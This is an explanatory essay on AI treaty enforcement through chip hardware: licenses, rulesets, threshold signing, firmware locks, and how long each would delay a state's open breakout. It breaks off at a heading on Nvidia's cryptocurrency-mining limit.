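# Can licensed AI chips restrain a state that openly breaks an AI treaty?

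## What is a breakout from an AI treaty, and what could a chip do about it?

An AI treaty is an agreement between states to limit how powerful an AI system anyone may build. No such treaty is in force yet, but several groups have proposed one. The proposals mostly work by controlling AI chips, the specialized processors on which companies train and run large AI models. Some would make the chips stop working when a license expires or when other states withdraw their approval. Others would only have the chips report how their owners use them. The difference matters most if a government leaves the treaty with the chips still in its data centers.

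One of the most detailed draft treaties comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step of arithmetic, and researchers measure training compute in FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The coalition would also ban keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored site. The H100 is a data-center chip from Nvidia, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic speed, they would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the hardware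 limit supports the ban on large training runs.

Treaty drafters target chips because they are harder to copy than AI's other ingredients. As O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, anyone can duplicate data and algorithms and send them around the world, whereas chips are physical objects and a few companies dominate their production. Ansari (2026) adds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that large training runs draw enough power for outsiders to notice, and that regulators can measure compute in FLOP.

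Locks are common in these plans. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, six of which include either a kill-switch or a licensing scheme that runs in the chip's own software. Seven rely on on-site inspectors, and four would have the chips produce evidence about how they are used.

### Cheating in secret and leaving in the open

A state can break an AI treaty in secret. It can build a hidden data center, report some chips as lost, or run a forbidden training job in a monitored building and disguise it. This works only while nobody notices, so the state has to limit the staff, the power draw and the traces it leaves on the hardware.

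In a *breakout*, a state openly stops obeying the treaty, or stops in a way that others will soon detect, and uses its chips for what the treaty forbids. Because it has physical custody of the machines, it can send the inspectors home, unplug the cameras and put its own engineers to work on the chips around the clock, without hiding any of it.

Scher and colleagues concede that their methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones. They would respond to overt violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and then with unspecified means of disrupting the project. They also accept that a breakout might be quick if AI chips still exist. If the coalition scrapped the chips and their supply chain, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They would still keep the chips for harmless uses, and rely on verification and the political will to enforce the treaty.

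Koopmanschap and Barten think one safeguard holds even in the worst case. If every chip is in a monitored facility, the operator can cut power to the whole building from a single point. That seems right when someone is cheating in secret, but in a breakout the operator is the state itself or someone the state can arrest.

Breakout also differs from lawful withdrawal. Many treaties let a member leave after a notice period, which gives the others time to prepare, but a state in breakout does not wait. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a four-month notice period for an AI treaty, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long. Finke also distinguishes ordinary agreements, in which a violator faces sanctions or a complaint to the UN Security Council, from agreements whose members hold the keys to each other's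 AI infrastructure and can halt it by withholding them. Finke assumes an ordinary agreement and concludes that reputation would be the main thing keeping a great power in compliance. The case for locked chips is that they might turn an ordinary agreement into one that members can enforce by withholding keys.

### Three designs

*Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes the options at length. Its scheme gives each AI chip a second processor that can confirm what the chip has done and, in some versions, restrict what it does next.

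A *verification-only chip* can prove facts about its use, location or software. For instance, it might prove how much compute a training run used without revealing the model. Outsiders cannot stop the chip from running. Aarne and Petrie say that verification cannot physically prevent a violation or force the owner to keep verifying. The owner complies for fear of what other states would do. Once a breakout begins, the owner can stop providing proofs, which would itself be a signal to other states, but the chips would keep running at full speed.

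A *ruleset* is a set of rules in the chip's protected software that automatically block forbidden computations, such as any training run above a certain size whose model has not passed a safety check. The same rules bind every owner. Changing them takes the signatures of the *approvers*, the states or bodies whose consent the chips require, so one state cannot rewrite the rules alone. Aarne and Petrie see this as one of the main attractions, because a member cannot suddenly abandon the agreement. It could still leave gradually by making chips without the rules, if it has the factories. A ruleset also applies whether or not anyone has noticed a breakout. But it is hard to write, because it must distinguish dangerous computations from harmless ones on technical evidence alone, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that this is entirely feasible.

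An *operating license* is a signed authorization that expires after a set time or amount of use. Without a valid license, the chip stops or slows down. Other states can then use *remote disablement*, either by sending an off signal or by declining to sign the next license. Remote disablement is cruder than a ruleset but easier to specify, because nobody has to define a dangerous computation. It also gives a great deal of power to whoever signs the licenses. Ansari considers the main objection political, because many states would refuse to let foreigners have that power over them.

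None of the three exists in a form that a treaty could rely on. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build adequate hardware security. Two years later, Ansari still listed off-switches in the chip, remote disablement and treaty-grade verification among the mechanisms that need research and development.

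### Signatures and seals

*Firmware* is the low-level software that starts a chip and runs it. Anyone who can replace the firmware can delete a rule or license check in it, so the chip has to reject any unapproved version. Digital signatures make this possible. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and uses it to compute a signature from the exact contents of a file. The chip carries a matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot create one. If anyone changes even one character of the file, the check fails and the firmware does not load. The H100 already has this feature, called secure boot, and CNAS points to a similar, more familiar mechanism that keeps unauthorized apps off an iPhone. A license can work the same way, as a short signed message that the chip checks before it continues.

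Forging a signature is meant to be infeasible, but an attacker who holds the chip can try to tamper with the circuits that check the signature. There are two standards of protection against this. A *tamper-evident* chip shows traces of tampering that an inspector can find. On a *tamper-proof* chip, tampering either fails or destroys the chip, for example by blowing microscopic fuses inside it.

CNAS considers tamper evidence the more feasible next step, and possibly sufficient where inspectors can visit occasionally. Ansari argues that it is the right standard for states in general, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. Under this standard, a government's attack on its own chips should leave evidence.

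This argument works for secret cheating but not for a breakout, because other states already know about the breakout or will soon find out without seeing a broken seal. Tamper evidence is still somewhat useful before a breakout. A state that rehearses its attack on registered chips risks an inspector finding the damage, and a state that doesn't rehearse will probably be slower when it breaks out. Once the breakout has begun, only the difficulty of the attack slows the state down.

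### Smugglers and governments

Much of the interest in chip locks comes from export controls, the American rules that keep advanced AI chips out of China and some other countries. The opponent of export controls is usually a smuggler or a company that wants chips it is barred from buying. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and warns that companies do not typically design commercial security features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

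Ansari divides the attackers into narrower groups. Commercial firms would mostly try to disguise their workloads or alter firmware, and signed firmware can in principle stop the alterations. Well-funded groups outside government could measure a chip's power use to extract its secrets, or disturb its voltage at the right moment so that a check gives the wrong answer. Governments have laboratories that can open a chip and edit its circuits with an ion beam. The H100's existing protections are designed for a much milder threat, strangers sharing a machine in the cloud. According to a RAND report that Ansari quotes, these protections "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

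The attackers' motives differ as well. Ansari's test for firms and smugglers is whether breaking the lock costs more than complying. Smugglers want to make money, so a lock that removes the profit is enough to deter them. A government that has staked its security on a training run will pay far more than the chips are worth. It can also order its chip designers and universities to help, and prepare for years.

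The number of chips a state needs favors the lock. A frontier training run takes tens of thousands of chips at once, whereas a smuggler can do good business with a few hundred and, as Aarne and Petrie note, a thief who wants to extract a single AI model may need to compromise only one device. Ansari finds it economically implausible that even a very capable state would edit or probe thousands of chips individually. The lock's strength therefore depends largely on whether the state can repeat its attack cheaply. It can exploit a firmware flaw on every chip of the same model, but physically altering one chip in a laboratory leaves the others locked.

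### Counting the days

Three measures let us compare the designs. *Circumvention time* is how long a state needs to make its locked chips usable again at scale. *Breakout time* is the time from the start of the breakout until the state gains the forbidden capability. *Warning time* is the breakout time left once other states detect the breakout, and it is the one that matters to them, because any negotiation, threats or sabotage must happen within it.

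To put numbers on these, suppose a state has 100,000 licensed chips and 20,000 *unlicensed chips*, all of the H100 class. Unlicensed chips work without an operating license because they are old, smuggled, home-made or exempt. Assuming that a state had none would be optimistic. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that states might stockpile chips before a ban, or hold them in military data centers that they will not open to outsiders. The example state's 120,000 chips are only about 0.6 percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide in the count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite.

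Each chip performs about 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, roughly 40 percent of an H100's rated speed, or 3.5×10^19 a day. The state wants to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. With no locks, the sum is short:

- 120,000 chips × 3.5×10^19 FLOP ≈ 4.2×10^24 FLOP a day
- 10^26 ÷ 4.2×10^24 ≈ 24 days

It would pass the 10^24 limit of Scher and colleagues within six hours. The violation is almost immediate, and the capability takes weeks.

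The numbers are illustrative, but 10^26 FLOP is a meaningful target because it is enough to train a model at or near the frontier of 2026, though perhaps not the best one. Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). They included models that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). On LessWrong, backslashN relayed a clarification that the figure also covers the later stages of training, and called it bad news for treaties that rely on counting compute (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" still allows for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more.

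The 24-day estimate could be too short or too long. It assumes that all the chips join a single run from the first hour, that nothing breaks, and that the data and code are ready. Problems with any of these would make the run longer. But the compute needed for a given capability falls by about a factor of three each year, on the trend that Scher and colleagues use. If that trend continued, the same state could match the same model a year later in about eight days.

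Locks change the sum in a simple way. Suppose that circumvention takes C days, and that the state trains on its unlicensed chips in the meantime. One sixth of its computing power is then available from the start and the other five sixths only after C days, which gives:

- breakout time ≈ 24 + (5/6 × C) days

The formula holds as long as the unlicensed chips do not finish the run by themselves first. A lock that takes 30 days to break would lengthen the breakout from 24 days to 49. If other states noticed on the fifth day, their warning time would rise from 19 days to 44.

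## What happens to seized chips when their licenses are not renewed?

The 49-day estimate assumed that the licensed chips stop on the day the breakout begins. In practice, the state could use them until their current licenses expired, so longer licenses would give it more use of the chips. Whether the chips stop at all depends on who can sign new licenses.

### From random number to halt

James Petrie, one of the two authors of Part III, has worked out the license protocol in most detail. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes to build thousands of small circuits, or security blocks, into each AI chip. Every block would do some simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and would do it only while it had a valid license. The blocks are so small that 10,000 of them would fill about half a percent of an H100. Each one goes through the same steps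 on its own:

1. The block generates a *nonce*, a random number that it will use only once.
2. The chip's owner sends the nonce to the approver.
3. If the approver agrees, it signs a license for that particular nonce with its private key, and the owner passes the license back to the block.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key in its own circuitry. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
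5. The allowance falls by one with each operation.
6. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its job, and the chip can no longer compute correctly.

The nonce is a random number that keeps an owner from reusing a license, because an old license does not match a new nonce. Petrie estimates that even after 36 trillion licenses, the chance of a new nonce matching an old one would be about one in 10^25. The large number of blocks is meant to make physical attacks harder.

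Every allowance starts at zero whenever someone switches the chip on. A state that unplugs its seized chips to move them somewhere safer therefore loses whatever allowance they had left. A power cut has the same effect. Ordinary chips would work again once the electricity came back, but these would also need new licenses. Outsiders who briefly cut a data center's power could therefore stop its chips for much longer, although data centers have batteries and generators to prevent such interruptions.

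### Why an off signal fails

Petrie chose licenses that expire because nobody can reliably send an off signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection. A state breaking the treaty could create most of these conditions in an afternoon by unplugging the network cables and, if the chips had radio receivers, lining the room with metal.

A seized chip with an expiring license stops working unless it receives a new license from outside, so the state cannot keep it running by cutting off communications. That would work only if the chip were designed to run until it received an off signal. The approvers can stop the chips by refusing to sign new licenses, without having to find or reach them. Petrie compares this to a dead man's switch, the kind of control that stops a train if the driver lets go.

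Treaty proposals do not always specify which kind of switch they mean. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which four include kill-switches, three include offline licensing, and only one includes both. A kill-switch that depends on a signal might be useful against a careless company, but it would do little against a state that openly breaks the treaty.

In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the think tank RAND call their version of the expiring license *offline licensing*. The chip needs no live connection, because the owner can load the license as a file. O'Gara and colleagues break the scheme into three parts: a license that sets how much work the chip may do, a meter that measures the work, and a mechanism that throttles the chip when the license runs out. The meter could track clock cycles, energy, data moved to memory, or hours.

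In the RAND scheme, as Ansari describes it, an unlicensed chip drops to 1 percent of its normal performance. Ansari likens this to Intel On Demand, a product that locks some features of Intel's processors until the customer pays for them. The basic idea is therefore already on the market, although Intel did not have to design its version to resist a government's attempts to bypass the lock.

In the example state, 100,000 chips running at 1 percent of full speed would do the work of 1,000 chips at full speed. Alone, they would need about eight years to finish the 10^26 FLOP run, and they would add only 5 percent to the output of the 20,000 unlicensed chips. If the throttle lets them work together, though, they could still do much that the treaty forbids, since 1,000 H100s would reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in 29 days.

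Security blocks would have to go into new chips, which take years to design and years more to replace the old ones. A state that broke the treaty before then would seize chips without them. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, therefore designed a simpler version that would need only a firmware update, which is the only way to add a lock to chips already in data centers. A firmware lock is easier to attack than one in the circuitry. Petrie estimated three months for a proof of concept, six for a more robust version and about a year until deployment. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 has the necessary security features.

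### How long should a license last?

The firmware paper gives an example of a license for 10^15 clock cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, which is roughly the speed of an H100, that lasts about a week. The example state's 100,000 licensed chips perform about 3.5×10^24 useful FLOP a day, so the allowance they have left at the start of the breakout is worth a lot:

- 7 days × 3.5×10^24 FLOP ≈ 2.4×10^25 FLOP
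- 30 days × 3.5×10^24 FLOP ≈ 1.04×10^26 FLOP

A week's allowance covers about a quarter of the training run. A 30-day allowance covers all of it, so the chips would lock only after the state had its model. If the state also used the unlicensed chips, a 24-day allowance would be enough.

For shorter allowances, the earlier formula needs one correction. If the chips have L days of allowance left and the state needs C days to break the lock, most of its computing power is missing only between day L and day C:

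- breakout time ≈ 24 + (5/6 × (C − L)) days

The table applies this to a lock that takes 30 days to break.

| Allowance left | Work done before the licensed chips stop | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 1.7×10^24 FLOP | 49 days |
| 1 day | 3.5×10^24 FLOP | 48 days |
| 7 days | 2.4×10^25 FLOP | 43 days |
| 14 days | 4.8×10^25 FLOP | 37 days |
| 30 days | the whole run | 24 days |

Even a 12-hour allowance takes the state past the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, so short licenses can only delay the dangerous capability.

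The state chooses when to leave, and it would presumably do so just after a renewal. It might also get another renewal before anyone notices. If the other states detect the breakout on day 5, shortly after the chips received new seven-day licenses, the chips run until day 12. The breakout then takes 39 days, and the others have 34 days of warning, still well above the 19 they would have had without a lock. But if the approvers spend a further week debating while a server keeps signing renewals, the state gets another week of computing at full speed. Petrie's firmware paper allows for automatic signing with chips that a regulator has authorized in advance. A treaty that uses it would need someone with the authority to turn it off quickly.

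All this favors short licenses, but they also burden owners who obey the treaty. The most obvious danger is that a failed connection to the approvers would stop these owners' chips too. Petrie recommends making licenses valid for several days, to allow time to restore the connection or use another channel, such as a satellite link or a courier with a storage device. Each renewal also requires the chip to send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces. The owner of a data center deliberately cut off from the internet may worry that even this small amount of data could hide stolen secrets.

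The number of renewals is also a problem, because each one can fail. Petrie estimates how many nonces the system would use by assuming a million chips, each with a thousand blocks that renew twice a day, which comes to two billion licenses a day. If one chip renewal in 10,000 failed, the example state's 100,000 chips would have ten stoppages a day with daily licenses, or one or two a day with weekly licenses. Large training runs usually split each step among all the chips, so one stopped chip can hold up thousands of others. O'Gara and colleagues raise the same concern about false alarms from tamper sensors.

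The approvers could also lose the private keys they use to sign licenses. Petrie would build the matching public keys permanently into the circuit so that nobody could substitute their own, but this also makes a lost private key impossible to replace. If a fire or an attack destroyed every copy, the chips would stop working permanently when their last licenses expired. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several countries, but each backup is another copy that could be stolen, and a thief with the key could sign unlimited licenses. Short licenses make the key harder to protect because the approvers need it every day and can't leave it in a vault.

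Short licenses would also make a mistaken shutdown more damaging. Other states might misread an accident or a faulty sensor as a breakout. With daily licenses, they would have only hours to correct the error before the accused state's chips stopped.

Existing chips may not be able to support short licenses. The firmware design records each used license by permanently changing a bit of memory, and Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. With 100 bits and a five-year life, a chip can accept one license every 18 days. With fewer than about 76, the licenses would have to last longer than 24 days, which is long enough for the example state to finish its run. Restarts make this worse, because the chip loses the rest of a partly used license when it powers off. As an alternative, Petrie proposes that the chip send a fresh random request for each license, as the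 later design does.

### Saving up for a breakout

A state that plans ahead could try to save its licenses. Under the firmware design, a license is a file that remains valid until the chip uses it. If the state ran its chips at 80 percent of capacity, it would save one day's allowance every five days. With seven-day licenses, it would need about 17 extra days' worth to cover the 24-day run, and it could save those in 85 days.

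Petrie proposes that before each renewal, the chip produce a signed report of the licenses it has used. A regulator would issue new licenses only once the earlier ones had been used up. This scheme would again depend partly on verification, because the regulator would have to read the reports and act on them in the months before the state openly broke the treaty, when it still appeared to be complying.

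The security blocks make it harder to stockpile licenses because each license fits only the block's current nonce, so old license files are useless. The allowance inside a block could still grow if the approvers signed for more than the chip used, but the designer could prevent this by limiting how much a block can hold. The state would also have to keep the chips on continuously, since any restart erases their saved allowance.

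Another option is to count hours rather than operations. An idle chip would then use up its license as fast as a busy one, so its owner could not save the license for later by leaving the chip idle. A chip can easily count its own clock cycles, but to count hours it would need a clock that its owner could not slow down or stop.

### Who can sign a license?

Expiry only works if the state cannot renew the licenses itself. CNAS's 2024 proposal for operating licenses had the chip's manufacturer or a regulator issue the license keys. That makes sense for export controls, where the issuer and the chips are in different countries. In a treaty among great powers, the country that breaks the treaty may also control the issuer, and could then renew its own licenses.

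If the American government held the only key for signing licenses, licensing would restrain every country except the United States. Giving the key to Nvidia would hardly change this, because a government openly breaking the treaty could order a company on its territory to sign licenses. Petrie also argues against leaving the decision to chipmakers, because a company might approve licenses just to avoid the bad publicity of refusing them.

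Aarne and Petrie discuss a version in which each government licenses the chips on its own territory. This would help governments control criminals and smugglers, but it would achieve nothing in a breakout, because the government breaking the treaty would renew its own licenses.

The alternative is to share the power to sign licenses. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first part of the same series, suggests requiring signatures from all or a majority of a set of governments. Petrie's firmware paper mentions a threshold of two thirds of the approved regulators. In general, a license needs signatures from any k of n approvers.

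The choice of k involves a strict trade-off. A state that holds one of the keys needs k − 1 allies to keep its chips running after a breakout. To shut down a state's chips, n − k + 1 approvers have to refuse to sign. The two numbers always add up to n, so every extra signature makes a breakout harder by one ally and an abusive shutdown easier by one refusal. With five approvers, each holding one key, the options look like this:

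| Signatures required | Allies an approver needs for a breakout | Refusals that stop a state's chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

Aarne and Petrie mention the one-signature rule as a way to prevent abuse. If a license from any major state is enough, a state's chips can be disabled only if all the major states agree. This protects each approver from the others, but it also means the lock cannot restrain any approver, or any smaller state that one approver is willing to license.

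If every state must approve each license renewal, no state can renew its licenses alone. But if the others refuse to renew the licenses of a state that breaks the treaty, that state can block their renewals too, and everyone's chips will stop within one license period. This would still delay the forbidden run. However, the other states would know that refusing could shut down their own AI industries, so they might hesitate or keep approving renewals while they negotiated.

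A majority rule seems best suited to handling a breakout. If renewal requires three signatures out of five, a lone violator can't renew its own licenses or block anyone else's. But great powers may not accept this rule. Aarne and Petrie point out that a majority could collude against one state, for example by throttling a type of chip used mainly there. They expect major states to insist on something close to a veto, which would give the states most capable of a breakout the most say over the rule meant to stop them.

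The problem is worst for an agreement between two powers, such as the United States and China. If one signature is enough to approve a license, the lock restrains neither power. If both are required, each power can stop the other's chips. Adding a third approver and requiring two signatures allows a compromise between these rules, but any two approvers can then put pressure on the third.

According to Ansari, no one has built a prototype of shared control, and it is still an open question what should happen when an approver doesn't respond. This could be a serious weakness in a breakout, when an approver's silence might mean refusal, a broken cable or a coup. If the system counted silence as refusal, an attacker could stop the world's chips by taking a few approvers offline. If it counted silence as consent, the state in breakout would have a good reason to take approvers offline to stop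 them from refusing.

### Updates, vetoes and extortion

Rulesets may expire too. In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement, all approvers sign each ruleset update, which is valid for a limited time. They suggest about one month at first, while designers are still finding errors, and perhaps three months later. If the owner hasn't installed a new version by then, the chip locks down. Without this deadline, a state could keep the old rules by never installing an update.

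A long lifetime is less dangerous for a ruleset than for a license. A chip with 80 days left on its license can run anything for 80 days, which is enough time for the example state to complete its training run three times. If the chip instead has 80 days left on its ruleset, it still blocks the forbidden run for that whole period, provided that the rules recognize the run.

The deadline also means that if the approvers can't agree on the next update, every chip locks down, including those of states that did nothing wrong. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some of the approvers extend the lifetime of the current version. In the simplest case, one signature would be enough.

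A single approver could abuse this by publicly agreeing to a stricter ruleset while secretly signing an extension of the old one and installing it in a few of its data centers. The chips there could not detect that stricter rules existed. Requiring a majority for extensions would prevent this, but it would also let a group of approvers block an extension to force concessions. Aarne and Petrie also consider having chips prove which version they run, although a state could claim to have lost the chips that still have the old one. Their most technical remedy is to keep each approver's key inside a secure processor that numbers its signatures and will not sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to future research.

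An approver could use its veto as leverage, withholding its signature until the others made concessions on trade, territory or access to technology. The danger is greatest if the approver has already found a way to unlock its own chips, because it can then disable everyone else's while its own keep working. Short expiry periods make such threats more effective because they leave less time to find an alternative to conceding. With weekly licenses, the others have at most a week.

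Aarne and Petrie also give the case for the veto. AI development might affect everyone's survival, so one could argue that it should continue only while all the major powers consent. Weaker approvers could use the threat of a veto to obtain stricter safety rules or a fairer share of the benefits. The veto would be easier to accept if it applied only to chips for AI research and not to those running existing services, because the economy could then keep working during a dispute.

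A more general safeguard is a minimum amount of computing that the chips always allow, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. A chip with an expired ruleset might still run anything in a small cluster with a slow network connection. It might also run models that the approvers once accepted as safe. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the series, describes a simpler version that partly throttles the chip and can't be revoked by anyone. Any of these would make extortion less effective, because a refusal to sign would no longer shut down hospitals or banks that depend on AI.

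Aarne and Petrie think that such a minimum would be very hard to build into early versions. It would also guarantee computing power to the state in breakout. A throttle to 1 percent leaves the state with little computing power, but an exemption for small clusters could leave it with much more. The example state could divide its 100,000 licensed chips into 6,250 groups of 16, each running at full speed. The exemption is safe only if the groups cannot train one large model together over slow connections. Ansari reports that startups have already used decentralized methods to train models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents, at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are far smaller than frontier systems, but the methods are improving quickly, so it would be risky to make the exemption permanent on the assumption that they will not scale.

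### Chips that a state claims to have lost

Licenses are most useful before a breakout, against a state that is hiding chips to prepare for one. A government could falsely report that some of its chips had sunk with a ship or burned in a warehouse, then install them in a secret data center. Aarne and Petrie call this the missing chips problem. Verification alone cannot solve it, because neither hidden nor destroyed chips send reports.

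If each license names a particular device, the approvers can stop issuing licenses for missing devices. Petrie's firmware paper recommends the same response when a surprise inspection finds that chips are gone. The state can hardly object, because asking for a renewal would reveal that it still has them. Refusing also does no harm to an honest state, since a chip that has been destroyed doesn't need a license. The approvers can therefore act without accusing anyone or establishing what happened to the chips. The decision would be much harder during an open breakout, when they would risk retaliation.

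Suppose the example state hides 10,000 of its licensed chips and claims to have lost them. If the chips had no lock, the state could use them to complete the 10^26 FLOP run in secret in about 290 days. Or it could save them for the breakout, when it would have 30,000 chips that worked without a license instead of 20,000. Those alone could finish the run in 96 days rather than 145. With security blocks, the hidden chips would have lost any remaining allowance when they were unplugged to be moved. With the firmware design, each chip might still have a stored license, but if all 10,000 had a week left, they could complete only 2.4 percent of the run.

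This too depends on who holds the keys. A government that can license its own chips could secretly renew the ones it has hidden, and other states would struggle to find out. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that it is easy to prove a signature exists by showing it, but proving that nobody signed an update would probably take evidence from every device that holds the key. The same would be true of licenses. If a license also needs a foreign approver's signature, that approver can check its own records to see whether it has licensed a missing chip.

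## Could the state rewrite the firmware?

Withholding licenses restrains a state only while its chips keep checking for them. A state that broke the treaty could try to install firmware without the check. If this worked, it would take far less work than physically altering the chips, because engineers could write the firmware once and copy it to all 100,000 licensed chips.

### How a chip rejects unauthorized firmware

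A signature check needs a starting point that the owner cannot edit. The manufacturer provides one in the *boot ROM*, a short program built permanently into the chip that runs first whenever the power comes on. The boot ROM checks the signature on the next piece of software before starting it, that piece checks the one after it, and so on until the chip is ready for use. The manufacturer must also fix the public key for the first check, or a fingerprint of that key, in the hardware. Otherwise the owner could swap in another key and sign any firmware.

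*FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, a page of the Linux kernel documentation, describes how two generations of Nvidia chips, Hopper (which includes the H100) and Blackwell, check their firmware at startup. A small security processor starts from its boot ROM as soon as the chip has power. The host computer then gives it the location of the next piece of firmware and a signature made with RSA, a widely used scheme, and a 3,072-bit key. If the signature is valid, the security processor starts that firmware, which then checks and loads the main software that manages the chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reports that on some boards a separate controller made by Microchip also checks the security processor's own firmware.

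Signatures do not expire, so firmware that Nvidia signed before it added a lock would still pass the check. *Rollback protection* blocks such firmware. The chip stores the lowest version number it will accept, in memory where that number can be raised but never lowered. Once an update has installed the lock and raised the number, the chip rejects every earlier version.

A license or ruleset that expires on a set date also needs a trustworthy clock, which *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists as a requirement.

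Current data-center chips have most of these features. Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that the chips run only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and it lists software rollback among the attacks that their confidential mode should resist. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* adds that Hopper systems on firmware 1.8.0 or later have no supported way to return to 1.7.1 or earlier. The measuring instruments are weaker. Ansari notes that the H100's performance counters, which are accessible through firmware, were built for debugging, not to withstand tampering.

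| Feature | What a lock needs it for | Status on H100-class chips |
|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM and signed firmware | Rejecting firmware without the lock | Present |
| Rollback protection | Rejecting old versions from before the lock | Present, according to Nvidia |
| Memory that the owner cannot rewrite | Recording which licenses the chip has used | Present, but the free space is unknown |
| Usage counters | Measuring how much of a license is left | Present, but not tamper-resistant |
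| Clock that the owner cannot change | Expiry on a fixed date | Absent from Nvidia's white paper |

### A lock delivered as an update

Petrie's 2024 firmware design needs only features that are already common. After the signed firmware has started, the chip looks for a license and checks that it names that particular chip, has a higher serial number than the last license used, grants a plausible allowance and has a valid signature from the regulator. The chip then permanently records the serial number, so the owner cannot reuse the license.

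The estimate of about a year until deployment rests on the design's simplicity. It needs no new circuits, every AI chip can already count its cycles, and the firmware does not have to identify what the owner is computing. Nvidia could load the lock onto new chips at the factory. For chips already sold, Petrie suggests that governments could compel owners to install the update, or that Nvidia could make it a condition of the warranty. A treaty could require its members to have the update installed. Inspectors would then want each chip to send a signed report of its firmware version, as the H100 can do with a secret key burned into it during manufacture. The report should also show that the chip now rejects older versions, but Petrie was not sure that current reports do.

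Petrie acknowledges that the design does not stop physical attacks, although these might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. Tampering with the usage meter and attacks on the part that halts the chip are also difficult to prevent in general. How well that part resists attack would depend on details that only the manufacturer knows. Petrie concludes that a firmware lock is not fully secure but might make workarounds unreliable or very expensive.

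### The chipmaker's key

For a treaty, the most awkward feature of this design is that it keeps the regulator's public key in the firmware, where only the chipmaker's signature protects it from changes. Anyone with the chipmaker's private key can therefore sign a new version that contains a different regulator's key or has no lock.

This undermines the arrangements for sharing the power to license. Even if five governments agreed that every license needs three of their signatures, Nvidia alone could unlock all of its chips with one update. The American government could order it to do so. China could not, but it could order Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, to unlock Huawei's chips. In its simplest form, a firmware lock therefore restrains a state only if the state's chips come from a company in another country.

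A state without such a company would have to steal the key or, as Petrie warns, persuade an employee to slip a weakness into an official release. Signing keys have been stolen before. In February 2022 hackers broke into Nvidia and leaked two of its code-signing certificates, which criminals then used to pass off malware as Nvidia software. The certificates were for Windows drivers and would not have unlocked a chip. But the key for chip firmware would be a much more valuable target, and a government could spend years trying to steal it.

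### One flaw opens every chip

The state might not need a key if the firmware has a flaw that lets an owner skip the license check. All chips of one model run the same code, so a flaw that works on one will usually work on the rest. Finding it takes about the same work however many chips the state has, so the lock loses its main advantage, which is that the state needs to unlock tens of thousands of them.

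The state can also look for the flaw in advance. Suppose that the example state has a working bypass ready on the day it leaves the treaty, and that it needs two days to install it everywhere. If its licenses have a week left to run, the chips never stop, and the breakout takes 24 days, as it would have without any lock. If the state begins searching only after it leaves, and succeeds after 90 days, the earlier formula gives a very different result:

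- 24 + (5/6 × (90 − 7)) ≈ 93 days

If detection came on day 5, the other states would have 19 days of warning in the first case and 88 in the second. They would not know in advance which case they were in. If they planned on 88 days, they might spend the first three weeks negotiating and find that the training run had already finished.

Patches help somewhat before a breakout. A chipmaker that learns of a flaw can release a corrected version and tell owners to raise the minimum version number, so that the faulty release no longer runs. Petrie points out that chips remain vulnerable indefinitely if their owners don't do this. A treaty could require prompt, verified updates, but the chipmaker cannot patch a flaw that only the attacker knows about. Petrie recommends independent testing and a bounty program that pays researchers to report flaws. Both would shorten the time a secret bypass keeps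 working. But a state that had found a bypass would have no reason to give it up for a bounty, and it might even leave the treaty sooner to use the bypass before an update removed it.

Outsiders are poorly placed to find these flaws first. Gu and colleagues studied the H100's confidential mode, which protects a customer's data from the machine's operator, and had to infer much of the design from patents, Nvidia's open-source driver code and the traffic between components. They found that a hostile operator could observe, and perhaps partly disrupt, the stream of commands to the chip. They also found 1,042 hardware registers, 0.02 percent of those they scanned, that still returned values after the protective firewall came on and whose functions Nvidia had not published. These findings don't provide a way around a license check, but they show how little other governments could verify for themselves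 about one built into a proprietary chip, while the chipmaker's own government could demand the complete design.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

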